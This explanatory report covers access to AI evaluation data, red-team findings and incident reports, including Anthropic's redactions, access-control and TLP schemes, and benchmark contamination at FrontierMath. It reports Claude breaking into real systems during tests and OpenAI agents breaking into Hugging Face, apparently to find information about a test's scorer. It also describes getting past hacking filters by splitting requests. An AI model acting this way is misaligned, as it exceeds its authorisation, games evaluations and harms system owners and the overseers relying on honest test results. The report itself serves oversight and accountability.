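# Who may see AI evaluation data, red-team findings and incident reports

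## What is shared, who holds it, and why access is limited

Companies that build advanced AI models, called developers here, keep three kinds of detailed records of how those models behave: data from tests, weaknesses that people found by attacking a model on purpose, and accounts of incidents in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised. Developers draw on these records when they tell governments, customers and the public that a model is safe enough to use. Anyone who wants to check that claim needs at least some of the same records, but some of them would be just as useful to a criminal or a competitor. Developers mostly decide for themselves who can read the records.

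Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's Claude models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for such risks, at least 200 employees receive the complete text, and staff with regular clearance receive a copy with minimal redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that must also approve any outside reviewer, receive the report too. Anthropic may withhold from an outside reviewer only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights. Everyone else reads the public version, from which Anthropic may also cut trade secrets, private details about individuals and anything that someone could exploit to cause harm. It promises to disclose that each cut exists and aims to give a brief reason.

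The practice goes back at least to a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic showed the passages it had cut from that report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. Members of the public see much less. In the report that Anthropic published in February 2026, entry 7.7 on the contents page reads only "Appendix redacted", so a reader learns that an appendix exists but not what it is about. Who should see the full text rather than only the public version depends on what the missing passages contain and what each reader would do with them.

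### What the records contain

Evaluation data are the test questions, answer keys, model outputs, transcripts and scores from tests of a model. The main result is usually a single number, such as the share of tasks the model completed. That score means little unless readers also know the set-up, including which version of the model took the test, how many attempts it had and whether its safety filters were running. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can interpret a developer's results more accurately if they know, for instance, whether the developer tested a variant that it had trained further for some purpose. The questions and answers provide more detail, and the transcripts provide the most, recording what the model received, wrote and did.

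A red-team finding is a weakness or dangerous capability that people discover by deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A one-sentence summary might give the fraction of attempts in which testers got past the filter on biological questions. The full finding includes the exact wording that got past the filter and the model's response. Anyone who has that wording can repeat the attack until the developer fixes the weakness.

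An incident report is a record of harm, a near miss or unauthorised behaviour involving a model, which a developer writes for its own use or for an outside body. The August risk report contains one that shows how much a headline can differ from the raw record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people, working through outside vendors, held some 133 million exchanges with Claude models between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters that block help with biological weapons were off. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message from that period, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They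 found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

So a public statement such as "we found no clear misuse" rests on people reading 92 transcripts, most of them chosen by a model. Automated searches do miss things, though this choice may well have been sound. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The episode also shows that the three kinds of record overlap, since a test transcript becomes part of an incident report once the model does something unauthorised in it.

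### Holders and readers

The developer holds most of this material because its own systems log what the model does. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's safety claims, may hold data from tests they write, but they depend on the developer for nearly everything else. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often can only send the model questions and read its answers, that the technical information they receive is limited and often unverifiable, and that they get days for their work when they might want weeks. The evaluator Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

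Rival developers have an interest because their models may share a flaw. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an exchange of safety information among six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Governments are involved as testers and regulators, and their legislatures as investigators. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from "incident reporting", by which it means a formal notice to a public authority after a defined kind of event. The distinction matters for near misses because many will fall below the threshold for a formal notice, and other people will hear of those only if the developer volunteers the information.

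Evaluators, rivals, agencies and contractors count as the developer's partners when they receive or produce restricted material. People affected by an incident and the general public usually don't have that status. Those affected, such as the owner of a server that a model broke into, may need only a few facts, but they need them quickly. The public, including journalists and independent researchers, mostly sees the headline and whatever details the developer chooses to publish with it.

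### Reasons to keep the circle small

Some of the material would help attackers. Anthropic withheld details from its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's defences against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons, partly because those details could help the people the defences are meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who are allowed to retrain a model and probe its safety filters learn from this work where the filters are weak and how to get around them, and that a leak of this knowledge would help adversaries.

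Trade secrets are a broader category. Anthropic's policy covers technical details of its models, training methods and other confidential business information. Test outputs can also reveal some of this information. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out features of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

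A developer may not be free to share personal or legally protected information. Transcripts contain what real people typed, and a contract with a customer or supplier may forbid disclosure. An incident file may also contain legal advice, and a company that shows this advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it confidential in court. These limits can justify redacting even a trusted reviewer's copy. Anthropic expects such redactions to be uncommon and says it will not make them merely because a passage is sensitive or might leak.

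The remaining reason to limit access is that tests can be spoiled, even without an attacker or competitor. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, and the test stops measuring what it was built to measure. This can happen by accident. Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model review a section of the August report. According to The Next Web, one criticism in that review was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked in. Since the developer itself may be the one that shouldn't see the questions, some evaluators keep a holdout set, a group of questions that they never show to the company.

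### Reasons to widen it

Checking claims requires the most detail. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous capabilities and raise fewer false alarms because they can rerun tests and find blind spots in the developer's methods. Continued access to the same model makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report, included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

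Fixing shared weaknesses requires narrower information, given to readers who can act on it. A company that learns of a new way past a rival's filter can test its own filter the same day. The Frontier Model Forum says its information exchange has led to concrete security improvements at member firms, though this is the organiser's own account. Anthropic said it published the lapse with its contractors because it wanted other developers to look for the same gap.

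People whose systems a model has entered can look for damage and change passwords only once they know about it. Anthropic says it notified those affected by the four break-ins. Members of Congress wanted more information. In a letter of 10 August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, and linked the request to national security and possible negligence. A follow-up letter from the office asked about the task prompts, the models' reasoning traces and whether the company could affirm that it had found every incident. The last question was a good one, given what the overlooked transcripts turned out to contain. This kind of public accountability goes into much more detail than a headline, and it comes from people the developer did not select.

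### Need-to-know, and the person nobody told

Two rules from ordinary security practice govern much of this access. Need-to-know means that a person sees restricted information only if a defined task requires it. Least privilege means that a person or account gets only the permissions the task requires. For example, a reviewer of the biology section of a risk report needs the biology transcripts but not the cybersecurity ones. Under least privilege, the reviewer's account could open only the folder of biology transcripts, could not change anything in it, and would stop working when the review ended.

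A second incident in the August report shows the kind of harm that least privilege is meant to limit. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks without the filters that block biological content. Tighter permissions would have limited what the key gave them access to.

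Information can also fail to reach the people who could act on it, even if nobody decides to hide it. For eleven months, contractors used Claude without biological filters, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic said that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so the staff who would have responded received no alert. The gap carried over into Anthropic's published February risk report, which did not account for the contractor platforms and rated the risk very low. The company has since corrected that rating to low. The unredacted report also omitted the gap, so an outside reader with access to it would not have learned of the problem either.

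The Frontier Model Forum attributes some under-sharing to vague mandates, which leave nobody clearly responsible for receiving or acting on a given type of information. It also warns against sending everything to everyone, which overwhelms recipients with material that lacks context. A workable need-to-know rule therefore has to specify who must be told as well as who may have access.

### Where the two sides collide

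A safety argument often depends on the sensitive passages, so a developer can't cut them without weakening it. For example, one claim in the August risk report is that the processes Anthropic used to train its models are somewhat unlikely to have produced harmful tendencies that its tests failed to find. Readers need to know something about those processes to judge the claim, but training methods are among the first things that Anthropic's policy allows it to redact. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the overlap between crucial intellectual property and information about risk can lead to disputes and redactions.

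In November 2026, after METR had studied internal data and concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions because, he said, what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR had described. The second reason is serious, because if fast progress is dangerous, it is also dangerous to publish how to achieve it. Yet the commercial motive would have produced much the same redactions, and someone who sees only the public text cannot tell which reason was decisive.

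In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it cut commercially sensitive text when the public benefit of publishing it was not commensurate with the commercial harm. The difficulty is that the company does the weighing and also bears the commercial loss. In its August report, Anthropic redacted one incident in full. The Mythos 5 review disputed this, judging the incident to be among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended and arguing that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. The review acknowledged that it was odd for a Claude model to assess a report on Claude models, but its criticism went against the company's decision, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The proposal was also modest, since a more abstract account would reveal less than the transcript.

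The usual solution is to let a few trusted outsiders read the fuller text and tell everyone else whether the redactions matter. Readers then depend on what those outsiders are allowed to say. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing in their review but had the right to veto its publication.

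## How an access rule is built

As that veto shows, permission to read a document does not include permission to publish its contents. A developer and its partner must agree on each separately, along with smaller matters such as who keeps the notes and when the accounts close. Many of the methods come from computer security, banking supervision and auditing, where outsiders have long worked with confidential information.

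### The parts of a rule

The developer first classifies the material, because passages in a single report can need different treatment. In a January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators might receive into four kinds: training data, the set-up of the deployed model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Each kind has three depths of disclosure. For test results, the shallowest is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a fact is true. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator who has only the attestation can cite it but cannot check it. The middle depth adds the test method, sample size and confidence intervals. At the deepest, the evaluator reads full reports and red-team transcripts.

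The developer then names the roles that may see each class. A role should be narrower than an organisation. For example, a rule should name "the two reviewers of the biology section" rather than "the government", which includes thousands of people with no part in the task. The list should also include the lawyers who check redactions and the staff who run the accounts, since they may see more than the reviewers do.

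The next part of an access rule is its conditions, which usually concern purpose, time, place and device. An account that opens only the biology transcripts and expires with the review sets the purpose and the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, gives examples of place and device conditions from other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, one side reads the other's source code on the owner's secured computers at the owner's lawyers' offices and takes no copies away.

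A limit on onward sharing sets what readers may tell colleagues, employers and clients. The developer also logs who connected, which files they opened and what they did. Logs help the developer detect misuse and let an evaluator who stayed within scope prove it. The developer can also see from them which lines of enquiry the evaluator is following, so the parties should agree on who may read the logs and when.

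Revoking access means closing accounts and collecting devices, either on a fixed date or as soon as someone changes jobs. A reader can still pass on what they remember, so the limit on sharing has to stay in force after the account is closed.

The last part is an appeal, which existing proposals cover in the least detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend in the September paper that a developer grant every relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it give the evaluator that reason. They do not name anyone who could overrule a refusal. An evaluator could take a refusal to the developer's board as an unresolved concern, but it would be better for a written rule to name the person who hears the appeal and set a deadline for an answer.

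### Access by role and access by attribute

Software has to turn an access rule into a yes or no each time someone tries to open a file. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US standards agency NIST, describes several ways to do this. The simplest is a list of permitted names for each file. However, the owner may never review the list after setting it up, so people accumulate privileges they no longer need.

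Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns people to roles such as "analyst" or "manager", and each role carries a fixed set of permissions. This is easy to explain and to manage centrally, but it becomes awkward when access depends on more than a person's job. If a reviewer may read transcripts only in the review room, only after recent training and only until Friday, the administrator needs a special role for that combination and another for each different combination. Security specialists call this growth in the number of roles "role explosion".

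Attribute-based access control decides each request when it is made. The software compares facts about the reader, the file and the surroundings, such as the time, location or current threat level, with a written policy. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hospital policy that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, without anyone editing the policy. An AI developer could write a similar policy that lets a person read a biology transcript if a contracted evaluator has assigned that person to the biology review, the request comes from a company laptop in the review room, and the review is still open. Changing the review's end date would then end access to every file at once.

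Attribute-based access is flexible, but it takes more work when two organisations share a system. They must define the attributes in the same way and keep them current, and the developer has to trust the evaluator's record of who is on the team. The NIST guide explains how to set up this kind of access but says it does not compare its cost with that of the alternatives. For three reviewers over two weeks, a list of names with an expiry date is probably enough. Attributes become more useful when several evaluators and agencies need different parts of the same material and the threat can change quickly.

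### What a traffic-light label permits

Neither method controls what readers pass on after reading a file. To limit such sharing, computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that mark how far a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted the current version, 2.0, on 1 November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

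| Label | Who may have the information | When a source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, only those present | Nobody can act on it effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for TLP:AMBER, when the source wants to exclude clients |
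| TLP:AMBER | Members of the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Recipients need support to act on it, but sharing it outside the organisations involved carries risk |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels | It would raise awareness in the wider community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to ordinary copyright rules | It carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

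Two of these definitions could surprise an AI developer. Under TLP:AMBER, "clients" means those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so an evaluator that also did security work for a rival developer could give the rival a finding it needed to protect itself. A source that wants to prevent this must use TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Under TLP:GREEN, the "community" is the whole cybersecurity and defence community unless the source defines it otherwise, so a working attack on a model could reach a very large audience.

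A source can add restrictions of its own, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission. FIRST does not present TLP as a formal classification scheme. The standard has no rules on encryption, storage or licensing, so a recipient could leave a TLP:RED file unencrypted on a laptop without breaching it. The labels also do not affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public agency may have to release a labelled document. Above all, a label binds only people who have agreed to follow it, not a stranger who finds a mislaid copy, and even those who have agreed face no penalty unless a contract or a law provides one.

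### What goes into a sharing agreement

A signed agreement can fill some of those gaps. In the September paper, Charnock and colleagues sort the terms of such an agreement into four groups: access rights, security and information handling, evaluator independence, and legal protections.

The access rights specify which systems, documents and staff the evaluator may examine. They should include a way to request more access, since nobody can predict where an unexpected result will lead. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) urges AI red teams to adopt a similar practice from security testing. Before testing begins, the host and the testers write rules of engagement that cover the scope, the kinds of attacker to imitate, the limits testers must not cross, and the timetable for disclosing, repairing and publishing what they find. The host agrees to allow publication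 after a grace period. In return, the testers stay within the agreed limits and report weaknesses through the agreed channel.

Information handling starts with a non-disclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises to keep specified material confidential. Notes need their own clause because they can contain almost anything the evaluator saw. The parties have to decide where to keep the notes, who reviews them before they leave the building, and when the evaluator deletes them. Early deletion protects the developer's secrets but destroys the evidence someone would need to check the evaluator's conclusions later. As a compromise, a third party can hold the notes in escrow and release them only under agreed conditions. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much developer control over notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

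The independence terms deal with conflicts of interest. Evaluators who hope for more work or a job from the developer have a reason to soften their findings, and those who leave for a competitor may take secrets with them. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators disclose their financial, professional and personal ties, rotate between reviews and wait before joining a company they assessed or one of its rivals. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from institutions they supervised. Few people have the expertise to assess advanced AI, however, and a ban on everyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of them, so the paper puts more weight on disclosure.

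The legal protections include a clause on compelled disclosure. An American federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an evaluator's records in the same way. A contract cannot override a court order, but the evaluator can promise to warn the developer, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Another clause, often called a safe harbour, commits the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without it, evaluators may narrow their tests to avoid a lawsuit. The scope needs careful drafting, because a tester following an unexpected lead can easily step outside limits written weeks earlier.

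The third clause preserves whistleblowing rights through an exception to the non-disclosure agreement. It should let an individual evaluator report serious danger or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the developer or the evaluator's own employer. According to the paper, this protection may add to developers' liability, and it is hard to define which events an evaluator could report. But without the exception, an evaluator who finds something alarming may have no lawful way to raise it if the agreement allows no other outside reporting.

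### Working inside the developer

All of these terms matter more in an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The September paper recommends parity, meaning that evaluators should see what the developer's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what senior alignment researchers see where that is the closer match. (Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend.) Evaluators could then test monitoring systems directly, interview the people who run them and compare their findings with the written records. Least privilege still applies, because evaluators would get the access of an employee doing a comparable job, not the chief executive's.

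The January paper instead defines fixed levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive mostly basic information, such as the topics the developer excluded from training and its claims about its own tests. At the middle level, they can also retrain the model on their own data and read detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods. At the highest level, they can also inspect the model's internal workings and read full internal reports and transcripts. All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues link these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. They accept that others may read the code differently and that developers may already give more access than they disclose.

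Fixed levels are easier to compare across companies than parity, which depends on what each company lets its own staff see. The levels also show how a shortage in one area can undo generous access in another, since an evaluator with only a few days cannot make much use of a thousand pages. Parity works better for unexpected questions. Anthropic has three evaluator levels of its own, and OpenAI has negotiated terms with four outside assessors, so neither approach has become an industry standard.

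For publication, the September paper describes four possible levels:

- The evaluator publishes nothing, not even the fact that an assessment took place.
- It publishes a statement naming the developer, the purpose and the dates, with no findings.
- It publishes a summary of the scope, the access it received, the main findings, the limitations and its recommendations.
- It publishes a detailed report that also sets out the methods, the evidence and the reasoning.

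Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unwelcome. The evaluator would keep editorial control and flag any redaction that changes how far a reader can check or rely on a conclusion. The paper also mentions an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings while still disclosing the evaluation's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but a company would have most reason to use it after a bad result, when the public most needed the report. The paper's final recommendations do not allow it.

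Serious findings may need to go to someone who can act on them without waiting for the next report. The simplest option is to have no formal route for this. METR's public report on a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 describes none, though Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring within a day. A second option is to make a named senior employee accountable for the response. Under a third, serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. Under a fourth, the most serious go to a government agency in a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues want developers to adopt the senior employee and board options now. They would add the government option as the practice matures, because companies may not volunteer for an assessment that could end with a report to the authorities.

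The authors concede substantial costs. Evaluators working on site will learn more secrets, some by accident. Staff may talk more freely in a corridor than in a formal interview, or they may move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. Assessments also take up the time of the developer's engineers and lawyers, and the few qualified evaluators may have to drop other work. Assessments may also uncover embarrassing or legally damaging information, a risk the authors say developers will largely have to accept. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take that risk.

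The paper concludes that the benefits substantially outweigh these costs. This is reasonable, but the direct evidence from AI companies consisted of METR's pilot, which one person carried out, and a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Neither could show how continuous access works over a year, or whether cooling-off periods prevent secrets from leaking.

### An invented finding and six readers

The following example is invented. A developer sells a model with filters meant to block help with hacking. An evaluator tests whether the model can break into a copy of the booking software that many hospitals use. It finds that splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces gets past the filters, and that the model then breaks in on 14 of 40 attempts. The evaluator wrote the test questions and keeps them from the developer as a holdout set. The developer has since blocked the trick in its own app,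 but the trick still works for business customers who connect their software directly to the model.

The finding has five parts. The conclusion is that the model can break into this booking software despite its filters. The score and conditions are 14 successes in 40 attempts, the model version, the time allowed and the splitting trick. The other parts are the transcripts, the test questions and the state of the fix. The six readers are the developer's repair team, the evaluator, a government testing agency, a rival developer, the security staff of hospitals that use the software, and the public.

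| Part of the finding | Repair team | Evaluator | Government agency | Rival developer | Hospitals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | All | All | All | All | All | Part |
| Score and conditions | All | All | All | Part | None | None |
| Transcripts | Part | All | Part | None | None | None |
| Test questions | None | All | None | None | None | None |
| State of the fix | All | All | All | None | Part | None |

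The repair team needs the conclusion to know which filter failed, and the score and conditions to reproduce the failure. It also gets transcript extracts showing the wording that got through, and it keeps its own record of the fix. It doesn't get the test questions, because engineers who had them could tune the filter to those questions and leave the wider weakness in place. Complete transcripts contain the questions, so the extracts must omit the task descriptions. The developer's systems may also have logged the whole test, so the agreement has to stop the developer's staff from opening those logs.

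The evaluator wrote the questions and ran the test, so it already has the first four parts. It needs the state of the fix to know when to test again.

The government agency uses the conclusion to decide whether to check other companies' models for the same weakness. The score and conditions let it compare results, and the transcript extracts help it recognise the trick. It needs to know how far the fix has progressed so it can advise public hospitals on how exposed they are. It doesn't need the original test questions because it can write its own, and another copy would increase the risk of a leak.

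The rival gets the conclusion, which gives it a reason to check its own model, and a description of the splitting trick. It does not get the score, which would reveal how capable the developer's model is, and it has no need to know which of the developer's products remain open to attack. Sinha and colleagues describe a case that supports telling rivals about flaws. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

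Hospital security staff need the conclusion because it names the software they have to protect. They also learn that the fix is incomplete, but not which route still works. The developer marks the notice it sends them TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so a hospital whose security is run by an outside contractor would have to ask before showing the contractor the notice, unless the developer had already given permission.

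The public learns that an outside test found a way past the hacking filters, because customers need to know this before relying on the filters. The developer withholds the name of the software for now. The parties are most likely to dispute this cell, because a vaguer statement would also benefit the developer commercially.

If criminals start using the trick against hospitals, four cells change. Hospitals get part of the transcripts, the commands that the model ran, so they can search their own systems for traces. The rival gets the wording that got past the filter, because attackers who lose access to one model may turn to another. The public gets the whole conclusion, including the name of the software, so that the warning also reaches hospitals the developer failed to identify. The public also gets part of the state of the fix, which is that the weakness is still open. Naming the software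 may attract more attackers, but the notice leaves out the trick, and operators who know about the danger can disconnect their systems.

The other 26 cells stay the same. The test questions remain closed to everyone but the evaluator because nobody needs them to stop the attack, and the evaluator will need them afterwards to test the repair. With attribute-based access, an administrator could open the new parts to the rival and the hospitals at once by raising the threat level, if someone had already written the emergency rule. Lowering the level later would close the files, but people who had read them would still know what was in them.

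A rule that lets the developer wait for a complete fix before publishing everything could keep the finding closed indefinitely. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and developers can only make attacks harder. The rule therefore also needs a review date, on which the parties decide again what each reader should see.

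## The FrontierMath test questions and who could see them

In the hospital example, the evaluator kept its test questions from the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, does the same with part of a mathematics test called FrontierMath. The arrangement is unusual because the developer, OpenAI, paid for the test and owns its 300 core problems. When Epoch announced FrontierMath, neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who had written the problems knew this.

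*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped produce hundreds of new problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. The best models of the time solved under 2% of them. Software can check every answer, and most answers are so large or complicated that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one, but this does not protect the test from a model that has had access to the answer key.

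### How seen questions spoil a score

A model that trained on the test questions can score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. An evaluator can check for it by comparing the model's score on questions the developer has seen with its score on a holdout set.

In a hypothetical test of 250 questions, the developer has seen 200. The model can solve 40% of such questions unaided, and it has memorised the answers to half of the seen ones. It gets those 100 right, plus 40 of the other 100 seen questions.

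| | Seen questions (200) | Held-out questions (50) | Whole test (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | 80 right (40%) | 20 right (40%) | 100 right (40%) |
| With half the seen answers memorised | 140 right (70%) | 20 right (40%) | 160 right (64%) |

Someone who saw only the 64% figure would have no reason to doubt it. The 30-point gap between seen and held-out questions reveals the memorising only if both groups are equally hard, so evaluators try to choose the held-out questions at random.

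A developer can also inflate a score without training on the questions. Suppose it builds twenty trial versions of a model, each able to solve half of all such problems, and runs them on the same 100 questions. Their scores will differ by luck, and the best will probably get about 59. If the developer keeps that version and announces its score, the score overstates the model's ability by about nine points. A holdout set can expose this too, because the model would score about 50 on fresh questions.

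Repeated testing can also help a developer find out which training methods work. The model then improves on seen and held-out questions alike, so no gap appears between the two scores. An evaluator with a holdout set can therefore check whether a score is inflated, but not whether the developer used the test to speed up its research. Much of the anger over FrontierMath was about the second possibility.

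### OpenAI's money and the missing name

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and received the questions and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

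Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the launch of its o3 model on 20 December. At the launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

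A contractor who had worked for Epoch made this public in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had told contributors not to email the problems or put them into shared online editors, and asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements. According to the contractor, most contributors believed the questions would stay private and only Epoch would run the test.

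Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had barred it from disclosing the funder or the funder's access, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming the lab, but had not done so systematically. In its later clarification, Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore don't explain why many contributors didn't know that an AI company was involved.

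Besiroglu's reply was also too reassuring about the holdout set, which he described as though it already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in a comment quoted in the same discussion that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. The clarification later described a nearly finished set of 50 problems and said OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This protects the set less than the word "unseen" suggests, because a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

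### A promise not to train

Until the holdout set was ready, outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's promise not to train models on the material, which Besiroglu described as a "verbal agreement" with Epoch. He added that developers benefit from a test that their models have not seen.

In a statement reproduced by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, an OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. The employee said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If that is right, o3 could not have gained from memorised answers or from repeated testing. Glazer's personal opinion was that the score was legitimate.

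Others wanted more than OpenAI's promise. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI sceptic Gary Marcus calling on the company to disclose its deal with Epoch and any direct or indirect use of the problems in training. On LessWrong, several people urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the test's contributors doubted this would help much, because outsiders might have no way to check compliance and developers often train on test data without noticing. Another commenter thought a written promise would still be useful, because it would increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

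The harder objection concerned uses that the promise did not cover. A developer that can run the test whenever it likes can try many small changes and keep those that raise the score. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* saw no problem with a private test that Epoch applied only to new releases. Some contributors may have believed they were building a warning sign for dangerous AI, and would not have wanted to help a company reach that point sooner. But one commenter asked why the problems mattered when OpenAI already had so many others to train on, and another thought informing the world about AI progress was worth some acceleration.

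The contributors' complaint has merit even if OpenAI's account is true. That account covers o1 and o3, but the company kept the problems and went on developing models. OpenAI would have to give a similar assurance for each new model, and to check it, an outsider would need records of who opened the files and when. Withholding the solutions makes most of this unnecessary, because OpenAI cannot train on Epoch's answers if it never receives them.

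As in the hospital example, withheld questions can still end up in the logs of whoever operates the model. For data security, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro through OpenAI's own web app and programming interface, so the withheld questions passed through OpenAI's systems. Epoch still had the solutions, but it had to trust OpenAI not to collect the questions from its logs. Models can also look for test material themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find information about a test's scorer.

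### The scores on seen and held-out problems

Epoch restricted access more tightly for Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems added after the original 300 (Tiers 1–3). Two of the 50 are public samples. OpenAI received 28 of the other 48 with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the questions and solutions for the remaining 20.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the access counts for both sets alongside the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

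| Part of the test | Problems | What OpenAI had | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, not held out | 237 | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4, not held out | 28 | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

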